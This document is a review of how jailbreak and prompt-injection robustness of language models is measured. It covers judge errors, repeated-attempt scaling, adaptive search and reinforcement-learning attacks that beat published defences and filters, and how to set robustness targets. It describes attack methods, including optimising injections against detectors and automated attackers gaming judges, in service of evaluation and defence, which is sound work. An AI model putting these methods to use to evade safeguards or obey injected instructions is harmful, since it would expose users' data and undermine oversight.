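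Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the distribution of these probabilities from a modest number of tries. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, and fit this curve to the number of successes for each request. For large numbers of tries, this leads to

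share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n ÷ N)ᵃ,

where a is one of the two parameters. A small value of a means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so the rate rises slowly. If 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and a = 0.4, about 16% remain after 1,000 tries. The attack success rate thus rises from 60% to 84%.

Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but either figure is a large improvement. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of tries increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text of a request had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM at first, but a higher one by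 15 tries.

The Beta distribution assumes that every request has some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If a model reliably refuses some requests, the prediction will be too high with enough tries. The fitted values also apply only to the combination of attack, model, judge and requests used in the fit.

### Are the test requests harmful?

A model can score badly because it answers test requests that it has no reason to refuse. The 160 requests described above were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps. On the first try, without a jailbreak, models gave answers that the judge counted as harmful to between 31% and 52% of the requests. In some categories, the share reached 80% to 94%.

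Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without giving the details it would need. The original study had reported a success rate of over 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a failure to enforce the policy.

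Including harmless requests in a test can give a worse model a lower attack success rate. If 30 of 100 test requests are harmless, a model that answers these 30 and refuses the other 70 has an attack success rate of 30%. A model that refuses all 100 has a rate of zero, although it is less useful and no safer.

Comparisons between categories have a similar problem, because a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the test's requests about adult content were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison meaningful if both sets of requests reflect what users send, because the rates then show how the model's failure frequency differs between the categories in practice.

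### How judge errors distort the rate

Even with suitable requests, the judge may accept failed attacks or reject successful ones. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true attack success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful. All three depend on a clear success criterion, because nobody can call a judge's decision wrong without one.

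In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet their measured attack success rates differ by 14 percentage points. The true-positive and false-positive rates in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
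| Successful attacks accepted (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks accepted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

This gives 50% for both systems. To estimate the error rates, the tester needs separate human labels for each model and each attack. For example, judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

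False positives matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones. The measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the counted successes are failed attacks. Even a model that resisted every attack would have a measured rate of 5%, so a developer who wants to show a rate below 1% needs a judge with far fewer false positives.

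#### One attack, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, and used three judges to score the answers. The first is a keyword rule that counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second is a trained classifier that scores how risky an answer is. The third is the language model Qwen3-30B, used to classify whether an answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and convincing it is.

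One attack translates the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0% under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Researchers who read Vicuna's 50 final answers found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which doesn't help the attacker even though it contains no refusal.

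No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier accepted none of DeepInception's answers, whereas Qwen3 accepted answers to 37.3% of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the answers, so they could not determine each judge's error rates. But their results show that changing the judge can change which attack looks strongest.

#### Repeated tries multiply the errors

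A judge's error rate that seems acceptable for single answers can be far too high for a test with many tries. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, 50 failed tries at one request have about a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false success. An attack that never works could therefore appear to succeed on about two in five requests.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same 50 requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak and at a common temperature of 0.8. In their main test, with one answer per request, the success rate for the unaltered requests was zero under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One of the researchers read the answers and put the rate at about 42%, but without a formal definition of success. Some of the increase came from judges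 accepting incoherent text, but the model also seems to have given harmful answers to many requests that it refused at first.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five kinds of attack on four open models, then used another automated judge to select answers that looked harmful. People considered only 1,437 of these harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges were on average slightly more accurate than a coin flip. False positives especially inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at a request.

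People labelled only answers that had already misled or convinced one judge. This left out the plain refusals that are easy to recognise, so judges are not necessarily this unreliable on all answers. The sample also cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. But it is relevant to attacks with thousands of tries, because these search for answers that a judge accepts.

The human labels also depend on the criterion for harm. People in this study labelled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Counting only useful help would give a lower success rate for the same answers.

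### How much does the rate vary between runs?

A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured this variation with four jailbreaks, five open models and two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave a verdict of "harmful" every time.

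Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps improving the request, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change. With the judge's temperature set to zero, the rates for one and ten verdicts were the same, which suggests that randomness in the judge's verdicts caused the whole drop.

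Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule, was for Crescendo, an attack that approaches the harmful request over several turns of conversation. The paper's introduction describes this effect as inflating the rate, but the detailed results show a fall.

The success rate usually varied by up to 20 points between runs with different random numbers, and by as much as 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute this partly to the small test set of 10 prompts, where each prompt accounts for 10 points. However, their formula for the margin of error assumes 1,000 prompts and five runs of each. At a success rate of 50%, the margin would be about 1.4 points with 5,000 independent runs, but about 13 points with 50. The exact size of the reported effects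 is therefore uncertain.

Requiring an attack to succeed in all ten tries measures something different from requiring at least one success in ten. If an attack works half the time, at least one of ten independent tries succeeds 99.9% of the time, but all ten succeed only 0.1% of the time. The first figure matters to an attacker who needs only one set of instructions. Repeated verdicts help remove random judge errors, but they do not correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

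Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove randomness from a model's answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless questions to two commercial models, ten times each, at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in 98.5% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58.5%. A single run can therefore be hard to reproduce even when the tester reports all the settings.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

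Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while a widely used model answers billions a day, so a model may pass every test and still fail regularly in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests in which none occurred.

They start with the probability that a request produces a particular harmful output. This probability can be far too small to show up in a few tries, but if the output is one specific sentence, the tester can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each word. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to justify the approximation

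−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᶜ,

where the constants C and c come from the ten most dangerous requests in the test set. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor for every further tenfold increase, Q(10,000) is about one in 460 and Q(100,000) about one in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They fitted the formula to a small sample, used it to forecast the highest probability in a much larger sample, and compared the forecast with the actual value. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, and 72% of the time across all sample sizes.

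The average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large relative errors were in forecasts of small probabilities, because the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones.

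A model can also become risky in use without any single request being very dangerous. If requests have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 requests.

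Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can express the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half, but it needed 100 to 500 answers per request.

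Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in 100 under the steered model, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a success. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another method whose estimates could be used in the same forecasts.

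The forecast's main assumption is that future requests resemble the test requests, and more precise estimates would not remove it. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their requests in response to the model's answers. An attacker who keeps the most promising request and improves it can reach a high success probability in far fewer tries than forecast.

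## How do language-model defences fare against adaptive attackers?

Someone attacking a language model can adapt by studying how the defence works or by using the model's responses to change the next attempt. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, call the first kind of attacker "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". Many designers of defences test against neither. They use a fixed list of known attacks, or they run a general attack method on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence.

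Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences with both kinds of adaptation in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Adaptive attacks had defeated image defences in much the same way years earlier.

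### Four ways to search for an attack

All the attacks repeat one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to success, keeps the best and uses them to write the next candidates. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attack: a program uses the model's gradients to choose which pieces of text to replace. Text changes in whole steps with unpredictable effects, so the researchers consider this method unreliable and used it on only one defence.
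- Reinforcement learning: a language model writes the attacks, and training rewards it for those that score well.
- Search: a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. Each case allows up to 800 queries.
- People: more than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they expected to work best. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to get high scores from an imperfect judge without actually succeeding. In one experiment, the attacking model did this through meaningless repetition.

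### Prompts, training, filters and hidden checks

The simplest defences add text around the material the model reads. Spotlighting marks part of the input with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks on these two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the user's request did not help when the injected text presented the attacker's task as a necessary part of that request. RPO uses optimisation to find a prompt meant to block jailbreaks, but attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time.

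Other designers train the model itself on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, is meant to ignore injected instructions. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office and travel tasks, but the search attack succeeded there in 96% of cases. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two other trained defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. All three defences had learned from attacks prepared in advance, a form of training that had already proved weak for image classifiers.

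A filter is a separate model that blocks suspicious text before or after the main model processes it. Hidden checks rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call was probably prompted by the material the agent read, so MELON blocks the call.

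The table shows how the defences performed on AgentDojo, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first successful attack, excluding cases where the search failed.

| Defence | Kind | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
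| Spotlighting | Prompt | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, so some of that resistance may come from blocking harmless material. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid obeying an injected instruction either by treating it as data or by dropping the text. A benchmark that only checks whether the model obeyed cannot distinguish the two, although a user who asked for a full translation of a document would notice the missing text.

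The experiment on MELON helps to separate the effect of feedback from that of knowing the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who could see the agent's responses but knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. Telling the attacker how MELON works raised this to 95%.

The second hidden check, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the answer omits the key. Reinforcement learning found texts that passed the check and still made the main model do the attacker's task instead of the user's. The main model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

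The choice of model can matter more than the defence. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test would have shown no room for improvement. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The researchers believe that a larger budget would bring these rates close to those of the other models, but they did not test this.

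The study tested all four filters on prompt injections. It did not include Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains, using written rules about allowed and forbidden content, to block jailbreaks. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well those classifiers work.

#### People against automated search

The human contest and the search attack shared 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each.

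This compares a single automated run with up to 500 people who could try each case, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have helped the search considerably. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. But many people can also attack a deployed system, and only one has to succeed.

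### Gradient attacks on agents

Gradient attacks are more dangerous when the attacker has a small model's parameters. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on agents built from Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, and counted an attack as successful if the agent called the tools the attacker wanted. Each defence failed in more than half of the 100 test cases.

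To get past a detector, they optimised the text against the agent and the detector together, as Carlini and Wagner had done with images. One trained detector flagged 61% of the original injections. After optimisation, it flagged 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

The original injections succeeded 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent, far less often than the optimised ones did on the defended agent. Both the attack and the defence differ between these two cases, so the comparison does not show that the defences made the agent weaker. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks. Their results apply most directly to open models.

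### Learning from each refusal

Attackers of commercial models have to learn from the models' outputs. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much this helps in 21 scenarios, such as guarding a password or deciding whether to accept a scientific paper. Three leading models each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered the earlier ones, while the defender started each round afresh. Fixed rules checked the defender's output, so the results do not depend on a language model's judgement.

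| Defender | Attack success in round 1 | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for the 15-round tests. In either version, a one-round test would have made all three models look almost immune. Success rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have produced higher ones.

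More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. To separate this effect from learning, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with and without the attacker's memory, allowing 15 attempts each time. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles with memory and none of 36 without it. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Seeing the earlier rounds also helped the defender, reducing the attack success rate from 57% to 31%. An operator who can recognise a returning attacker may therefore benefit from keeping the conversation history, although the attacker can often open a new session.

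Results varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a repeat with 60 battles per defender, Opus gave away the password 30 times and Gemini only 3 times. When the attacker forged a reviewer's score to get a paper accepted, Gemini fell for it 26 times and Opus never did. Adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the original task over later contradictions stopped every attack in two scenarios that involved false authority, where 23 of 90 had worked without it. It made no difference in the password scenario, where 18 of 45 attacks worked either way.

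These models produced text but did not use tools, and most individual comparisons had only five battles. The attacking models may also have refused to try some strategies that a person would use.

#### One message or a conversation

In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 commercial models and also attacked the models in conversations, where the attacker could respond to refusals. Testing the models under both conditions makes the report useful, even though Cisco sells security products for AI systems and has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

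| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The rate was not always higher in conversations, and for Amazon's Nova Lite it was almost 35 points lower. An attacker in a conversation could use the best single prompt and stop, so a conversation should never do worse if the requests are the same and the attackers are equally good. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns, so the gap between the rates does not measure the effect of conversation alone.

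The single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, some of which a developer may reasonably allow. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add. Their percentages depend on Cisco's own definition of a successful attack, and finished products could resist more attacks.

### Training on more attacks

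Developers use automated attackers to find a model's weaknesses, then train the model on what they find. The attacker with the highest success rate supplies the most training examples, so it seems the natural choice. He et al. tested this reasoning with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and supplied 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and supplied 4,282.

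They then trained two models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of the model's own behaviour on clean inputs. They attacked the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in training. The table gives the number of tasks that the most successful of the three methods broke. The last column is for attacks collected with PIPETTE, their own method.

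| Model | Training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four set-ups. But each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and only one of the differences is larger than two tasks, or 5 points. For the Llama model, the collections were almost the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection of successful attacks always makes better training data, but it does not show that a larger collection is usually worse.

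PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the strongest defence in every set-up, so size itself is not the problem. He and colleagues think the other two attackers kept rewording a few successful strategies. PIPETTE uses a language model to describe the strategy behind each attack, and rewards the attacker for successes not explained by the strategies already collected. This is a plausible reason for the improvement, although the three attackers also differed in how they sampled their attacks.

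Defensive training can make a model refuse too much. The undefended Llama model completed 40% of ordinary tasks, but only about 16% after imitation training on attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith. The full PIPETTE method also rewards the model for individual words that suit the user's task, and the model trained with it completed 41%.

#### A stronger defence or a weaker attacker?

The full method lowered the success rate of an adaptive automated search from 92.5% to 10% on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B. The search could make up to 248 attempts at each task.

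However, the attacks came from a small model with 4 billion parameters and no instructions specific to PIPETTE. It could learn from the agent's responses but did not know how the defence worked. The same search succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against a small version of MetaSecAlign, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* reports 96% for the 70-billion-parameter version. That study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and allowed more than three times as many queries. The models and tasks also differed, so the weaker attacker may not explain the whole gap. PIPETTE's low attack success rates need to be confirmed with a stronger attacker that knows how the defence works.

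### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice a manipulation and requires no new training. In Cisco's tests, Conley and Chang found that turning on this reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks in conversation by 44.8 percentage points. They kept the rest of the test the same, but the result comes from a single model, and xAI may have trained its reasoning and non-reasoning modes differently.

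Results from the human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* are less consistent. The contest included Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without reasoning, on five tasks with no defence. With reasoning, a larger share of the submitted attacks worked on three tasks and a smaller share on two. The share fell from 28.8% to 10.7% on one task and rose from 2.9% to 12.8% on another.

The contest was not designed to test reasoning. Participants chose how often to submit and earned more points for shorter attacks, so many kept editing attacks that already worked. This makes the individual rates unreliable. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the large improvement in Grok would occur in other models or with prompt injections.

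### The rates that developers publish

Some developers now report how prompt-injection success grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic has published these figures for several Claude models in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from a VentureBeat article.

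| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark of injections | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark of injections | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds on the same benchmark, which is good evidence of progress. The rates for older models come from other tests, so they cannot be used to extend this trend backwards. Other companies' models did much worse than Opus 5. The best of them, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%. Anthropic published this comparison itself, so independent replication would be valuable.

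An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts, even with the safeguards on. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a computer.

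For agents that use a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. But real attackers do not choose their attacks at random. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker who combined known techniques, and describes this as a meaningful risk. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

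### Is an unlimited attacker the right standard?

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes that the attacker knows the defence and has ample computing power. Its aim is to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how much work that takes. The paper accepts that some security, such as encryption, depends on how much computing an attack needs, but breaking good encryption would need more than anyone has. It argues that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of rented graphics cards provides nothing comparable.

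This standard is easier to justify when an attacker can find a working attack once and reuse it many times. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful attacks and sent them again. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against the other two. Someone who wants to attack users of a commercial agent can often buy access to it, practise in private and send only the version that works, so limiting the number of attempts against each victim would give little protection.

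The opposing view is that most attackers are neither this skilled nor this patient, so making attacks harder prevents real harm. The same researchers accept part of this argument and recommend filters as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks. Lower success rates also matter when an attacker hides one fixed instruction on many web pages and never sees the results. If agents read that instruction 10,000 times, cutting the success rate from 20% to 0.2% would reduce the number of victims from 2,000 to 20.

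Testers have to measure whether a defence makes attacks harder. In the human contest, MELON reduced the share of submissions that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%, so an attacker needed about 28 times as many submissions for each success. For five of the six models, however, a larger share of submissions worked with PromptGuard than without it. Differences in the participants' effort may explain this, but the contest results provide no evidence that PromptGuard made attacks harder.

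The two sides disagree more about who the attacker is than about the evidence. The success rate of a single attempt is close to the right measure for a criminal who sends the same text to everyone, but a low rate gives little assurance against someone who wants one company's files and can practise on the same agent. This is one reason some designers no longer rely on the model to resist attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards fixed rules outside the model, as in CaMeL. *The Attacker Moves Second* left such systems out of its search experiments because most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against an agent that fixes its plan before it reads the attacker's text.

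## How should a robustness target be stated?

The purpose of a robustness target is to prevent a particular harm, and that harm determines what the target has to specify. Consider an assistant that reads and answers a company's email. The company fears that an outsider will send a message with hidden instructions, and that the assistant will obey them and send out confidential files. A weak target for this system would be:

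*The attack success rate on a public prompt-injection benchmark will be below 1%.*

A developer could meet this target by testing against a static attack, allowing one attempt per case, and using a filter that blocks half of ordinary email. The table gives a complete target for the same system.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant sends any content of the mailbox to an address that the user has not approved, according to the mail server's log |
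| Attacker's knowledge | Knows how the assistant and its filters work and can practise on a separate copy, but cannot see the model's parameters |
| Permitted changes | Any text or attachment in the attacker's own emails, but no access to the user's account |
| Attempts | 1,000 emails to one user |
| Time and computing | 80 hours of specialist work and $10,000 of computing |
| Success rate and confidence | At most a 1% chance that any of the 1,000 emails succeeds, shown with 95% confidence |
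| Usefulness | At least 95% as many ordinary tasks completed as without the defence |

The figures are examples, and the company would have to base its own on what the files are worth. If a competitor would pay $200,000 for them, an attacker can afford far more than $10,000 of computing. Defining failure by the server's log avoids the errors a judge would make. The last row prevents the developer from meeting the target by blocking most email.

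### From attempts to trials

By the formula for repeated tries, a success rate of 0.1% per attempt gives an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts a 63% chance of at least one success. To hold this chance to 1%, the success rate p per attempt must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01,

which gives p ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

The tester must then show that the true rate is no higher than p. If it were exactly p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. A tester who runs 300,000 trials without a success can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the test plan allows one success, the same claim needs about 474,000 trials.

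A system that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. At half that rate, the chance is 22%. To pass nine times out of ten, it needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

The next table applies the same calculation to other numbers of attempts, always with a 1% limit on the chance of any success.

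| Attempts | Highest rate per attempt | Trials needed without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 15 | 1 in 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A million attempts could come from 1,000 attackers with 1,000 attempts each. If each attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one almost certainly will. Limiting each attacker's chance of success is therefore not enough when a single success by anyone would be a disaster.

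Attackers learn from their failures, so real attempts are not independent. A tester can allow for this by treating a campaign of 1,000 attempts as one trial. If about 300 independent campaigns all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that an attacker of this kind succeeds in at most 1% of campaigns. This also takes about 300,000 attempts, but it requires no assumption about how the attempts within a campaign affect each other.

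Percentages close to 100 can make a system look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an automated test, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18. But if each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

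The confidence level applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. An attacker who searches differently may still find a successful attack that the trials missed.

### When rare failures are easy to find

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), measured both how often a system failed on random inputs and how long people needed to make it fail. They wanted to build a system that avoids even a single catastrophic failure, and they used injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute for catastrophes. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block every continuation that introduced an injury to a character.

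The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary stories, then added adversarial examples in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate of injury and suggested replacements that would lower it.

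The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious passages in a random sample of 100,033. That is about one failure per 50,000 passages, although with only two failures the true rate could be as high as one in 16,000 at 95% confidence. The classifier without adversarial training also missed 2, so a random sample of about 100,000 labelled passages could not show whether that training had helped.

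Timing the contractors did show a difference:

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per adversarial example, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per adversarial example, without the tool | 20 | 44 |

The training doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, but it still took less than an hour. The tool cut that time by about 40% in the final case, so anyone setting a target based on human effort also has to specify what software the attackers may use.

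The researchers decided in advance how much usefulness they would give up. They made the classifier as strict as they could while keeping raters' preference for the filtered text above 48%, at 95% confidence, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. At this setting, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. These rejections did little harm because the language model could write another continuation, whereas an email assistant can't generate a replacement for a genuine message that its filter rejects.

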